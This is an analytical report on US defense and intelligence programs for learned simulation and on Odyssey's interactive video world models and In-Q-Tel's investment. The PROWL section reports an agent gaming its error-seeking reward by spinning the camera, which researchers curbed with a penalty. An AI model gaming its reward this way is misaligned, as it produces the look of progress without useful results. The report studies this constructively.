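DARPA's TIAMAT program is based on the hypothesis that many rough simulations, along with a few detailed ones, will teach a machine more than one very realistic simulation would. Noorani and colleagues argue that even the most advanced simulations leave out too much, that a machine can overfit to a simulator's version of physics, and that learning in a detailed simulation takes too long for uses such as the Air Force's 24-hour planning cycle. The simulations need to share what the program calls semantic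 anchors, which are ideas that hold in all of them. For example, doors come in many designs, but they all give access to something. A robot that has learned this from crude doors in ten simulated buildings may recognize the function of a door it has never seen.

DARPA planned two 18-month phases, the first for transferring skills between simulations and the second for transferring them to real machines. ExecutiveGov reported that the agency originally expected to cut the number of participants from six to three after the first phase, but by March 2025 Noorani and colleagues counted 14 teams, most of them led by universities.

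In the first-phase test, each team's software gets an hour to explore unfamiliar indoor and outdoor simulations, then receives a new task to carry out. The second phase follows the same format at an undisclosed site, using a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree and allowing eight hours for practice. Another contest is for autonomous racing cars. The planned measures include how long a system takes to adapt and whether it finds the right objects in the right places, but the 2025 paper sets no passing scores and reports no results.

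If TIAMAT's hypothesis is correct, realistic pictures alone are a weak reason to pay for a world model. They might still help with perception by showing a robot the same sign in fog, at dusk or half hidden by a tree. They would probably help less with control, because an image of mud doesn't show how much force a robot's leg will meet. A model that cheaply produced many different places could also supply the variety TIAMAT needs, even if each place was slightly wrong. But the program depends on knowing what the simulations have in common, and a generated video doesn't include a list of its objects and their uses.

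Only one team's plan, from Florida International University, explicitly mentions world models. The team plans to draw on video-generating AI, but it wants to produce abstract models that are closer to a compact set of rules than to video. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that high scores in simulation often fail to predict success on a real robot, so only trials on real hardware will show whether any team's method works.

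### Snow Globe

In-Q-Tel's own researchers have built Snow Globe, which simulates people's decisions rather than physical scenes. It uses large language models to play open-ended war games, in which players can propose any move they can describe instead of choosing from a fixed list. That freedom makes such games hard to program by hand. A conventional simulator can calculate how far a missile flies, but nobody can write a formula for how a foreign minister will respond to an ambiguous threat. A language model can at least produce a plausible response, whether for a minister, a general or a journalist, without new code for each one.

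*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project with the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation. The partners designed a series of games in which people played alongside or against simulated characters, to study how intelligence staff and conversational AI could work together, ideally to do things that neither could do alone. They concluded that war games were a useful setting for such tests. The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published the article in December.

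Snow Globe has some of the strengths and weaknesses of a generative world model. It learned from general data and can handle situations that its developers did not foresee. Because each response becomes part of the history that shapes the next, a game can drift into events that read well but would never happen. However, Snow Globe does not have to track where a truck is or whether a bridge will hold the truck's weight. Snow Globe shows that In-Q-Tel and the CIA were working together on learned simulation before the Odyssey deal, but not that either had a use for generated video.

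### Ender's Foundry, DISCORD and older war-gaming code

The Department of War declared simulation a priority on January 9, 2026, when a memorandum on AI strategy set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of them, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and shorten the loop between simulation developers and users. The name presumably refers to *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who trains for war in simulated battles. Each project has a single accountable leader and reports monthly to the deputy secretary, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

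Under the memorandum, new purchases should also favor suppliers that can deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and the department must add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts within 180 days. If a company like Odyssey sold to the department, it would then probably find it hard to allow training simulations, for example, while forbidding the use of its model to develop weapons.

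DARPA's DISCORD program implements Ender's Foundry. The agency published the solicitation on May 15, 2026, about a month before Odyssey announced its funding round, with proposals due July 9. *DISCORD* calls for a "tactics engine" that would combine live sensor data with high-fidelity simulation and keep producing new tactics as a battle changes. The engine should offer commanders several quite different strategies instead of a single best one. An enemy with similar software might work out the best plan and prepare for it, but would find it harder to predict which of several good plans a commander would choose.

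The program is due to last 24 months, in two equal phases, with separate work on the engine, on cooperation between people and machines, and on experiments in live adaptation. G2Xchange's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* lists the methods DARPA wants. Two of them show how the engine might work:

- Reduced-order modeling replaces a detailed physics simulation with a smaller one that keeps only the behavior that matters. A computer can then run many versions of a battle in the time that the full simulation would need for one.
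- Online dynamics learning updates the model while data is still arriving. If an enemy drone turns more sharply than the simulation assumed, the simulated drone starts to turn more sharply too.

A model that learns dynamics in this way resembles a world model that predicts abstract states. Neither DARPA's description nor G2Xchange's list mentions generated video or gives a numerical target. Sweetspot, which tracks government contracts, says in its summary of DARPA's briefing slides that the current planning process is too slow for modern war, but it doesn't say how much faster DISCORD should be.

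DISCORD calls for high-fidelity simulation and TIAMAT for rough simulation because the two programs use it for different things. TIAMAT's simulations only have to give a machine broad experience, since it will adapt when it reaches the real place. Errors in them can add useful variety. DISCORD's simulations have to help a commander judge which tactic is likely to work in a particular battle, where the same errors could get people killed.

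Much of the money is still going to older software. In August 2026 the start-up Code Metal won $80 million to make WarMatrix, the department's war-gaming environment, usable by AI. The company expects to cut some analyses from months to days, according to *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming* (Fore, 2026). Its chief executive, Peter Morales, told Fore, "We're not replacing decades of validated code." Fore doesn't connect the deal to Ender's Foundry, although the deal fits the same aim.

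The Air Force is also expanding AFSIM, its framework for simulating military operations. Infinity Labs, one of the firms involved, has a December 2025 contract with a ceiling of $85 million, according to Federal Compass. Actual spending may be far lower, and Federal Compass has recorded only $300,000 so far. Defense Daily reports that work on AFSIM should continue until February 2030.

Validation, which Morales mentioned, is an obstacle for world models. Military analysts have spent decades checking older simulators and learning where they go wrong. A generative model would need similar checks, and a new version could change its behavior everywhere at once. The department wants new models within 30 days of release, which would make the checking harder. Putting AI on top of old code avoids much of this problem, because the AI can suggest what to simulate while the old code still calculates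 what happens.

### CyPhER Forge

The most detailed plan for learned simulation comes from a program for testing aircraft. DARPA's solicitation *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (February 2026) says major defense programs take an average of 12 years to deliver anything. Flight tests can account for a quarter of an aircraft's development cost and more than half of its development time. Pilots fly thousands of test points by hand, each a chosen combination of conditions such as speed and altitude, and often repeat them. Engineers then use less than 5% of the data.

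DARPA's main goal is to get as much information from a tenth of the test points, for example from 300 points if a conventional plan needed 3,000. To do this, the agency wants to pair an AI agent that decides what to test next with a digital twin, a simulation of one particular aircraft that is kept up to date with flight data.

The digital twin starts from conventional physics models of airflow, structure, engines and controls. These are accurate but too slow to run during a flight, so the teams will train a much faster model to imitate them. The faster model also has to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Testing then goes through a loop:

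1. The twin predicts how the aircraft would respond to various maneuvers and how far each prediction might be wrong.
2. The AI agent picks a safe maneuver that should teach it a lot.
3. The aircraft flies the maneuver while instruments record what happens.
4. The twin corrects itself with the new data, and the agent chooses again.

The agent's choice in the second step is an optimization problem. It looks for the maneuver *a* that gives the largest value of

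E[U − U′(a)], subject to P(unsafe | a) ≤ r

Here U is the twin's total uncertainty now, U′(a) is its uncertainty after the maneuver, and E is the expected value. The condition on the right limits the probability of an unsafe event to r, a risk level people set in advance. Without that condition, the agent would tend to choose dangerous maneuvers, because the twin's uncertainty is greatest for flight near the aircraft's limits. Engineers approve the plan before takeoff and supervise the flight.

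DARPA sets numerical targets for almost every part of this loop. In the second phase, the twin has to make a prediction in under 1 second, down from 10 minutes in the first phase, and absorb new data in under 10 minutes, down from 24 hours. The agent must miss fewer than 1% of safety violations and need human intervention in fewer than 10% of its maneuvers. DARPA also sets stretch goals. The minimum score for efficiency in exploring the aircraft's limits is 6 and the stretch goal is 10, which suggests that DARPA might accept a gain somewhat below tenfold.

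For the final comparison, DARPA wants the system to fly its own test plan on an experimental aircraft that has already been through a conventional one. There are no results yet, because DARPA planned for the companies to begin between October and December 2026. The first phase is due to last 12 months and the second 18 months.

The twin would be a world model in the broad sense, because it learns to predict how an action will change a state. It could not usefully simulate a street, or even a different aircraft, without retraining. But it would give engineers known physics, measured quantities and an estimate of the error, whereas a generated video looks just as sharp when it is wrong.

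### The search for general world models

The table sorts the programs by how they produce their simulations. For some programs, the numerical goal comes from a contractor rather than the government.

| Program | Sponsor and date | Type of simulation | Numerical goal | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Modelers | DARPA, undated | Hand-built causal models | Projections in weeks or hours | None in DARPA's description |
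| One World Terrain | Army, with Vantor since 2019 | Hand-built, from images | Accuracy better than 3 meters | Moved to production in 2026 |
| TIAMAT | DARPA, under way by 2025 | Mostly hand-built | Transfer to real machines in a day | None in the 2025 paper |
| WarMatrix upgrade | Department of War, 2026 | Hand-built, with AI added | Months of analysis cut to days | None yet |
| DISCORD | DARPA, 2026 | Partly learned, for a particular battle | None public | Too early |
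| CyPhER Forge | DARPA, 2026 | Learned, for one aircraft | Tenfold cut in test points | Too early |
| Snow Globe | In-Q-Tel and CIA, 2025 | General, but in language only | None public | Games with human players |

No program in the table uses a general world model of physical scenes, and no known public US contract or solicitation requests one by name. The evidence on DARPA, the Army and the Air Force is better than the evidence on the Navy, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency or IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research office. Classified contracts would not appear in this evidence.

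The Air Force has come closest to asking for a world model. In April 2026 it asked small companies for software that could take a set of coordinates, gather data about the place and build a background scene for training autonomous systems, according to Sweetspot's *AI Framework for Multimodal Scene Construction and Data Generation* (2026). According to the text on HigherGov, another contract database, the scenes should be large, dynamic and realistic. A world model seems suited to this, but the scenes also have to work with simulators of radio and infrared sensors. A metal roof that looks dull on camera can be bright on radar. Ordinary video doesn't capture this difference, so a model trained on it would probably need a good deal of new data. The Air Force also wants each scene to match a real location, while the main advantage of a world model is its ability to invent places.

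The Army has paid for an early study of a related idea. Aptima, a military training and readiness company, received an award to develop GODDESS, a software engine that would generate scenarios on demand, in several kinds of data, for AI developers when real examples are scarce. Like the Air Force's request, this project is closer to the business of Bifrost AI, In-Q-Tel's other holding in generated scenes, than to Odyssey's. Neither project clearly requires a simulation that responds to a user's actions frame by frame.

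Odyssey's rivals show little sign of having undisclosed military customers. World Labs promotes its latest model, Atlas, for turning images into 3D worlds that people can explore and edit. It suggests using Atlas for games and other creative work, but not for defense, though a company may leave military customers off its website. The Pentagon has been quicker to buy AI that works with text and plans. In March 2025, for example, Scale AI announced a multimillion-dollar deal to supply AI agents for military planning under a program called Thunderforge, NBC San Diego reported.

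Military simulation programs may first use generative models as an addition to conventional simulators. *World Models* describes a method in which a conventional simulator calculates where everything is and how it moves, and a generative model then turns the result into realistic video. Nvidia's Cosmos-Transfer1 works this way. The Army could keep its measured terrain and tested rules, and use the generative model only for weather, light and surfaces. Soldiers and robots would get more realistic images, while the conventional simulator would still determine whether a bridge is standing. But this use would leave out the ability to predict events, which Odyssey is trying to sell.

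## How Odyssey built its world models, 2023 to May 2026

Oliver Cameron and Jeff Hawke founded Odyssey in late 2023, after years of building self-driving cars. They first planned to make 3D worlds for films. By May 2026 the company was making interactive video instead and had added defense to its list of possible uses.

### From self-driving cars to film

Cameron had co-founded Voyage, a self-driving car company that Cruise bought in 2021, and then spent two years as a vice president at Cruise. Hawke was on the founding research team at Wayve, a British company whose AI drives cars. The two spent time together at a 2023 AI conference in London and started Odyssey later that year, according to Air Street Press' *Odyssey raises $310M Series B for world models*. Air Street Capital, Odyssey's first investor, publishes Air Street Press.

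A self-driving car has to predict what other people on the road will do, because it may brake too late if it reacts only after a pedestrian has stepped out. At Wayve, Hawke worked on FIERY, a forerunner of a model called GAIA. Kahn reported in *Two self-driving car guys take on OpenAI’s Sora, Kling, and Runway* (2024) that GAIA can start from a single video frame and generate a realistic street scene as it goes along, and that Wayve uses the results to train its driving software. In *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’* (Goldman, 2026), Cameron said that he and Hawke found it "magical" that a machine could predict the future, and wondered whether it could do so beyond roads.

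Hindsight may have partly shaped that account. In 2024 Cameron told Kahn about a different link between the two industries. He said that driving software works out a 3D world from flat camera images, and that visual effects do the reverse.

Odyssey made its plans public in July 2024, when it had 13 full-time staff and $9 million from GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, and smaller investors. It was developing four AI models for professional filmmakers, one each for 3D shapes, materials such as water and cloth, motion, and lighting. Artists would guide them with text, drawings or still images. The effects in the *Avatar* films took hundreds of artists many years, and Odyssey co-founder Oliver Cameron hoped a team of five could eventually make similar ones in six months for $50,000.

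He also thought the internet held too little 3D data to train such models, so Odyssey would have to collect its own. In November 2024 EQT Ventures led an $18 million Series A round to help pay for this. *A new frontier for generative models* (Cameron, 2024) describes a 25-pound backpack carrying six cameras, a motion sensor and two lidars, which measure distance with lasers. Someone wearing it could record forests, caves and buildings that a sensor-covered car could not reach. Odyssey began collecting data in California.

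The company also wanted a new way to store 3D scenes. Most films and games use meshes, surfaces made of small polygons, which are good for tables and spaceships but poor for hair and leaves. Gaussian splats, which build a scene from soft-edged blobs of color, are good for a cat's fur but poor for large flat surfaces. Odyssey hoped to combine the strengths of both in a format that artists could edit and relight.

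Five weeks later, Odyssey's first world model, Explorer, used ordinary Gaussian splats. It turned one image into a 3D scene in about 10 minutes, according to Cameron's *World Models for Film, Gaming, and Beyond* (2024). An artist could open the scene in standard 3D software and change it by hand. Garden Studios in London tried Explorer's scenes as backdrops on its virtual production stage. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, invested in Odyssey and joined its board.

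### The turn to interactive video

Explorer could add some movement, such as falling snow or flowing lava, but this was less developed than its still scenes. In May 2025, the company released Odyssey-1, which generated interactive video frame by frame without building a 3D scene. A new frame could arrive 40 milliseconds after the user pressed a key. Cameron likened the result to "exploring a glitchy dream", although it could stay coherent for five minutes or more.

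Cameron explained why he was betting on real video, though not why Odyssey had moved away from splats. Most researchers had trained interactive world models on games such as Minecraft, whose images, movements and physics are simple. Ordinary video is much harder to learn from, but there are decades of it, and it shows people doing far more than any game allows. This approach presumably made the backpacks less important. Some of the footage for Odyssey-1's final training may have come from them, but Cameron didn't give its source.

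Press coverage of the June 2026 funding round, such as The Decoder's *Amazon, Nvidia, and AMD bet $310 million on AI startup*, described Odyssey as a maker of "3D world models". The label fits Explorer but is misleading for the later systems, which generate flat video frames that show a 3D world. When a user moves down a simulated street, the buildings change perspective more or less as they should, so the model must have learned something about space. But the user doesn't get a 3D file to open in other software, and can't measure the width of a doorway as an Army planner might with One World Terrain.

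Hawke drew a similar distinction in a June 2026 talk, which Air Street summarized in *From driving the world to dreaming it*. He separated Odyssey's models, which predict how a scene will change, from "spatial intelligence", which captures a scene's appearance and structure. He gave World Labs as an example of spatial intelligence. "Interactive video models", the term on EQT's *Odyssey* page, better describes what Odyssey makes.

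### Odyssey-2 and Odyssey-2 Max

Odyssey-2, released in October 2025, lets users change a video by typing while it plays. Odyssey started with a conventional video model, in which later frames influence earlier ones, and retrained it in stages to generate each frame using only what came before it. Cameron (2025) wrote in *Introducing Odyssey-2* that it produced a frame every 50 milliseconds, or 20 frames a second, while most conventional models needed one to two minutes to produce 5 seconds of video, 12 to 24 times slower than real time. He called Odyssey-2 "nascent" and said the company was still working on long-term memory and on letting users steer through a scene.

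A larger version, Odyssey-2 Pro, followed in January 2026 and could run for minutes. Cameron (2026), in *The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here*, put its speed at 22 frames a second, slightly above the figure in Odyssey's software documentation. Odyssey also let outside developers build the model into their products. In one mode, a developer supplies a description and a timetable of actions and gets back a finished video. A developer could run the same scene twice with one action changed, though the videos might also differ by chance.

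Odyssey-2 Max, released on April 21, 2026, has about three times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) as Odyssey-2 Pro. Odyssey used ten times as much computation to train it, on several hundred of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cameron (2026), in *Introducing Odyssey-2 Max*, describes three stages of training:

1. The model learns from a large amount of general video how things look and move.
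2. It learns to respond to actions and to instructions for particular tasks.
3. It practices staying stable over long rollouts.

The model creates images by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Odyssey trained it to need only a few steps, since more would be too slow for live use. The company also found a way to train on sequences up to 20 times longer than in earlier work, because some events make sense only given what happened much earlier.

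Odyssey compared its models with others on the benchmarks VBench 2 and PAI-Bench. The table gives the physics scores for Odyssey's models and two of Nvidia's. Higher scores are better.

| Model | VBench 2 physics | PAI-Bench physics |
|---|---|---|
| Odyssey-2 | 48.58 | 89.50 |
| Odyssey-2 Pro | 49.67 | 91.67 |
| Odyssey-2 Max | 58.52 | 93.02 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B (Nvidia) | 35.61 | 91.70 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5-14B (Nvidia) | 44.92 | 93.50 |

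Cameron wrote that Odyssey-2 Max had the highest physics score of any world model in the comparison. It did on VBench 2, by a wide margin, but Nvidia's larger model scored slightly higher on PAI-Bench. He also reported that motion had become smoother and that people, objects and backgrounds stayed more consistent as the model grew. In Odyssey's own figures, however, all of these measures fell slightly from Pro to Max. Background consistency, for example, fell from 95.84 to 94.08, though image quality rose from 67.46 to 71.17. Cameron also said that Max was more physically accurate than conventional video models, but Odyssey did not include any of them in its comparison.

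The jump on VBench 2 is still good evidence that a larger model learned more about how things behave. But the benchmark assesses how faithfully a video depicts mechanics, heat and materials, so a good score doesn't mean that a simulated truck would stop in the same distance as a real one. Hawke seems to accept this limit. When asked about physics in June, he recommended conventional fluid-dynamics software for modeling turbulent flow precisely, and learned simulation for crowds and objects in contact.

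### PROWL's search for errors

A video can also look convincing without responding correctly to the user's actions. If a robot turns left in a simulation but the picture keeps moving forward, the robot will learn the wrong effect of turning left. Recordings of people do little to fix this, because people mostly do ordinary things and the recordings contain few of the rare events where models fail.

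PROWL, which Odyssey released on May 12, 2026, trains an AI agent to find those failures. Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, tested the method in Minecraft. They used Wan2.1, a publicly available video model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of Odyssey-2. They first trained it on recordings of people looking for caves in the game, then began a loop:

1. The agent plays the real game while the program records the video and the agent's actions.
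2. The world model receives the opening frames and the full list of actions, and predicts the rest of the video.
3. The program compares the prediction with what really happened. It measures both the overall error in the images and the error in how each part of the picture moved.
4. The agent gets a larger reward for a worse prediction, so it learns to look for situations that the model handles badly.
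5. The recording goes into a store of hard cases.
6. At intervals, the world model trains on a mixture of hard cases and the original human recordings. The human recordings keep it from forgetting what it already knew.
7. The program scores the stored cases again. Those that the model has learned to predict drop down the ranking, and the agent has to find new ones.

For a recorded sequence τ, the score is

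score(τ) = z(image error) + λ · z(motion error) + Δ(image error)

Here z expresses an error relative to the average in the store, and λ sets the weight given to motion. Δ is the change in image error since the last scoring, so a case loses priority as the model gets better at it.

An agent that gets rewards only for errors will find a cheap way to cause them. Hawke said in his talk that it would stand still and spin the camera very fast. Spinning produces large errors but teaches the model little that is useful. The researchers therefore penalized the agent for behaving too differently from an ordinary Minecraft-playing agent. It maximizes

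E[score(τ)] − c · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the expected value, π is the agent's policy and π₀ is the ordinary player's. KL measures how much their choices differ, and c is the strength of the penalty. With c at 0.5, the agent still ended up spinning the camera. With c at 1.0 or 1.5, it found failures that the model could learn from. The agents in these stronger settings discovered 27 combinations of actions that appeared neither in the earlier data nor in recordings of the ordinary player. The agent with the weak penalty found none of them.

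To see whether the search itself helped, Güzel and colleagues gave another copy of the model the same amount of extra training on games played by the ordinary player. They tested all versions on 300 clips of people doing unfamiliar tasks, such as building a waterfall or a house. The average motion error was 28.16 for the original model, 25.61 after ordinary extra training and 24.60 after PROWL. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from extra training alone.

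The agent's search helped more in unusual situations. On the 27 new combinations, PROWL's motion error was 9.1% lower than that of the model with ordinary extra training. In 10.8-second rollouts, PROWL reduced one standard measure of visual difference by about 7%, while ordinary extra training did not improve it.

These gains are modest, and the researchers ran each setting only once, so some of the differences could be luck. They also used one version of PROWL for the unfamiliar tasks and new combinations, and another for the long rollouts. They did not show that a single version was best at everything, or that the method works outside Minecraft.

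PROWL's military use is also limited by its need for a real environment to check each prediction against. Minecraft can provide the correct result thousands of times. Hawke (2026), in *Introducing PROWL*, suggests using physics simulators or tests with real robots in the same way, which could work for a drone flying through a building. But nobody can stage thousands of real battles, so a model of combat would have to learn from conventional simulators and would learn their flaws too.

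### Starchild-1 and Agora-1

Odyssey's first models were silent. It released Starchild-1 as a research preview on May 16, 2026. The model generates sound and video together, at up to 24 frames a second, while the user types, speaks or takes actions. A user can explore a place, talk with a character, script the dialogue or have a narrator accompany them.

Sound and video are hard to combine because they change at different speeds. A video frame lasts about half as long as a phoneme, the smallest unit of speech, and an error in either sound or video can quickly spoil the other. Odyssey started with Ovi, an existing model that makes fixed clips with sound, and retrained it to generate each moment using only what came before. It then gave sound and video separate memories that update at their own rates (Cameron 2026, *Introducing Starchild-1*).

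Cameron calls Starchild-1 the first multimodal world model. Hawke said only that he knew of no other shown in public. According to Air Street Press, nobody has yet made a benchmark for interactive sound and video, so the model has no scores to compare. Over long runs, its places and voices still drift from how they began. Soldiers might one day use such a model to practice talking to residents at a checkpoint, but the practice would be of little use if a resident's voice or face changed halfway through.

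Agora-1, which followed on May 18, puts up to four people or AI agents into the same simulation. Earlier systems generated all the players' views together, Multiverse as one split screen and Solaris as one long sequence that grew with each added player. According to *Agora-1* (Cameron, 2026), both had trouble keeping the world consistent when players lost sight of one another.

Odyssey divided the work between two learned models. The first keeps a list of facts about the game, including each player's position and health, and predicts how the list changes when someone acts. The second draws the scene from each player's viewpoint. A player who walks behind a wall stays on the list, as in a game engine. Developers can edit the list directly, for example to make a new level. Of Odyssey's later systems, this one comes closest to deserving the "3D" label, though players still receive flat video.

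Both parts learned their rules from data, unlike a game engine. For the first part, Odyssey used the internal records of GoldenEye, a 1997 James Bond shooting game. Cameron describes the current list of facts as "relatively simple" but sees no fundamental reason it could not grow. He gave no frame rate or benchmark scores.

Agora-1 is probably the most relevant of these systems to military training, because units train together and an instructor needs to know where everyone is. It also has the most obvious obstacle to real-world use, since a game keeps a perfect record of every player's position and health, but no one has such a record for a busy street. Odyssey would have to estimate that information from video or sensors, or train on a conventional simulator that already stores it.

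### What it costs to serve a user

Cameron has said that each person using Odyssey-2 through its developer service needs one Nvidia H200 chip, which can cost up to $40,000, according to Goldman. Many chatbot users can share a chip because they spend much of their time reading and typing, but a world model has to keep producing frames for as long as someone is connected.

The hourly cost is very low compared with the price of the chip, because another user can take over when the first one leaves. Odyssey-1 cost $1 to $2 per user-hour in May 2025. A year later, Hawke said the Agora-1 demonstration ran on a single H100, an older Nvidia chip, for about $1.50 an hour. He estimated that a $30 monthly subscription could cover 10 to 15 hours of play.

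For a government customer, the number of simultaneous users would matter most. If 500 soldiers each needed a separate Odyssey-2 simulation at once, the chips alone could cost $20 million. Renting them would be cheaper for an occasional exercise, but an agency working with classified data might have to buy its own. Training a robot could cost far less. At Hawke's price, 10,000 hours of simulated practice would cost about $15,000, though Odyssey-2 needs a newer chip than the one he priced, and Odyssey-2 Max may need more than that.

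### When defense joined the list

In 2025 Odyssey listed many possible uses for its models, but not defense. Its posts about Odyssey-1 and Odyssey-2 and its recruitment page, *Build something magical*, named gaming, film, education, social media, advertising, training, companionship and simulation. "Training" could include military training, but nothing in these lists suggests that Odyssey meant that. On December 20, Cameron added robotics, science and healthcare.

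The January 2026 announcement of Odyssey-2 Pro mentioned "intelligence applications". The phrase more likely meant AI products in general than spying, because Odyssey often calls its models a new form of intelligence.

On February 12, 2026, *Odyssey Announces Investment from NVentures and Samsung Next* (Cameron, 2026) listed defense with robotics, gaming and education, in the first known company list to include it. In April Odyssey offered defense partners early access to Odyssey-2 Max. Its posts on Starchild-1 and Agora-1 also mentioned defense, but Hawke's post on PROWL did not. None of these posts described a military product or named a military customer.

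Games were still the company's best-documented business. By early April 2026 Odyssey had run 610,000 simulations for users in 184 countries, and its first major corporate partner was an unnamed large gaming company, according to Thursday Ventures' *Odyssey Investment Opportunity* (2026), a letter offering investors a share of the coming round. In-Q-Tel had already committed to invest, according to the letter.

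## How In-Q-Tel came to back Odyssey, February to August 2026

In-Q-Tel published an essay on world models on February 25, 2026, less than two weeks after Odyssey first listed defense among its uses. Odyssey announced its funding round on June 17, and In-Q-Tel added the company to its public portfolio that summer. Neither has explained why In-Q-Tel invested. The best clues are what In-Q-Tel wrote about the technology beforehand, the terms it usually offers and the order of events.

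### In-Q-Tel's essay on world models

The essay, by Bekele and colleagues, was the second post in a series on physical AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world. The picture at the top is dated February 13, but In-Q-Tel's winter recap gives the publication date as February 25.

*What Is Physical AI?* (Waite and Golota, 2026) had opened the series on February 4. Its test for physical AI is "generalizable physical reasoning". A system passes if it learns how the physical world works and can apply that knowledge to new tasks, places and machines. An industrial robot that repeats a programmed weld fails, as does a system that relies on a hand-written model of the world. Excluding hand-written models would rule out most of the military's existing simulators. Waite and Golota give simulations and digital twins as examples of software that can pass without a body. Odyssey could therefore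 count as a physical AI company even though it makes no robots.

Waite and Golota divide a physical AI system into three layers. In a drone that searches a building, they would work like this:

1. The interface layer connects the drone to the world. It includes the cameras, rotors, onboard computer and battery.
2. The interpretation layer is the world model. It works out from the camera images where the corridor and doors are, and predicts what would happen if the drone went left or right.
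3. The action layer contains the policy, which uses those predictions to choose a move.

Engineers have traditionally worked mostly on the interface and action layers, while people supplied the understanding in between. A new sensor or site could force a team to rebuild much of the system. With a general world model, a skill learned on one machine could carry over to another. In-Q-Tel has more reason than most investors to want this, because it holds stakes in several makers of drones and autonomous boats.

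Waite and Golota go further and write that most physical systems fail because the middle layer is missing or too closely tied to one task, but they give no figures. The researchers behind DARPA's TIAMAT program also count problems with perception and control as causes of failure, and a better world model would not fix a problem such as a dirty lens on a drone.

Bekele and colleagues concentrate on the middle layer and describe three kinds of world model:

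- Visual models learn mainly from images or video.
- Multimodal or sensor-fusion models combine video with other signals, such as radio, sound and series of instrument readings.
- Physics-informed models have physical constraints built in, such as how joints move or how fluids flow.

Odyssey-2 Max is a visual model. Starchild-1 adds sound, which makes it multimodal, but none of the models Odyssey had announced by the summer took radio signals as input. They also weren't physics-informed in this sense, because Odyssey wants its models to learn physics from video.

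### From activity patterns to mission rehearsal

The use in the essay that sounds most like intelligence work is to combine video, radio, sound and instrument readings to detect "patterns of activity" and point out anomalies to a human operator. Bekele and colleagues do not explain how a model would do this. One common approach is to measure how unlikely the model thought each new observation was:

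surprise = −log₂ p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Here an observation, o, could combine a camera image with the radio and sound readings from the same moment. An event to which the model assigned a probability of 90% has a surprise of about 0.15, and one at 0.1% has a surprise of about 10. Suppose a model monitoring a port has learned that radio traffic rises whenever ships unload. If ships then unload in radio silence, the surprise jumps and an analyst investigates, although neither the unloading nor the silence would seem odd alone.

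Odyssey would be a strange choice for this work. It has concentrated on making scenes that people can steer, while an analyst watching a port needs a model that scores real events. The work would also require radio data, which ordinary video doesn't contain.

Mission rehearsal is closer to what Odyssey sells, but Bekele and colleagues mention it only once, in the same sentence as creative design tools. They write more generally that simulation could let people rehearse and explore scenarios safely before acting in the real world. Their other examples are civilian. Tesla simulates what might happen if one of its cars turns or accelerates. Data-center operators could test a sequence of maintenance steps before carrying it out, and factories could look for subtle changes across many sensors.

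Tesla is the only company mentioned in the essay's discussion of world models. Bekele and colleagues do not mention Odyssey, a government agency or a military program. Waite and Golota had promised a later post on why physical AI matters for national security, but this essay barely covers the subject. In-Q-Tel may have published that later post, but its winter and spring recaps do not list it.

The essay's warnings are more specific than its list of uses. Bekele and colleagues warn that errors can compound, and they call for staged trials. They also argue that benchmarks alone are not enough, that developers need data on rare failures, and that operators should be able to check a model's assumptions, its confidence and how it tends to fail.

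By these standards, Odyssey had only part of what In-Q-Tel wanted. PROWL, its method for finding a model's errors, was a serious attempt to collect rare failures, though Odyssey had tested it only in Minecraft and did not release it until May. The company's main evidence for Odyssey-2 Max was its benchmark scores. Its announcements described no way for a user to see how confident the model was in a particular frame. In-Q-Tel may have hoped to improve this, or may have judged it too early to expect such a feature.

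### The June funding round

Usage figures in Thursday Ventures' letter to investors suggest that In-Q-Tel had committed to Odyssey by about April, well before the public announcement. If vetting took two or three months, as one chief executive recalled it taking in the early 2000s, In-Q-Tel's staff could have been examining Odyssey while Bekele and colleagues were writing their essay. The essay and the investment could then have come from the same research, but In-Q-Tel has not confirmed any connection.

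On June 17 Odyssey announced a $310 million Series B at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Natural Capital led the round, and its general partner Jay Zaveri called the deal the firm's largest investment to date. Amazon, AMD Ventures (the chipmaker AMD's investment arm), GV, EQT, In-Q-Tel and other unnamed investors also took part. GV and EQT had backed Odyssey before.

Odyssey did not say whether its $1.45 billion valuation included the new money. InvestGame's *Odyssey* (2026) describes it as a post-money valuation, meaning the new money was included. If so, the company was worth $1.14 billion just before the round, and the new investors together bought about 21% of it.

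Odyssey had about 55 employees at the time. It had previously raised roughly $27 million, according to The Next Web, so the new round was more than 11 times that total. Private money already dominated the field when In-Q-Tel invested, and other companies had raised similar sums. Runway, which began with AI video, had raised $315 million in February at a valuation of $5.3 billion, and World Labs had raised $230 million.

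### Nvidia and the missing $15 million

Accounts of the round disagree about whether Nvidia invested. The Decoder, which credits the Financial Times, lists Nvidia's venture arm among the investors, as does the summary line of The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). The Next Web reported the same day that Nvidia was "nowhere in the Series B". Odyssey's press release does not name Nvidia. Neither does Air Street Press, whose publisher was Odyssey's first investor and would probably have known if Nvidia had taken part.

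An early version of Odyssey's announcement may explain the confusion. Cameron (2026), in *Our $325M Fundraise to Accelerate World Simulation*, gave the same valuation but a total of $325 million, and listed Nvidia and an investor called Axiom. The page is dated June 8, but the surviving copy dates from May 28, so Odyssey apparently drafted it in advance.

Odyssey seems to have revised the page before the launch. On June 17, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (Dotson, 2026) linked to Odyssey's funding page as the source for the lower total. In August, AMD's lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026), described the round in almost the same words as the draft, but gave the total as $310 million and left out Nvidia and Axiom. This report therefore uses the $310 million figure.

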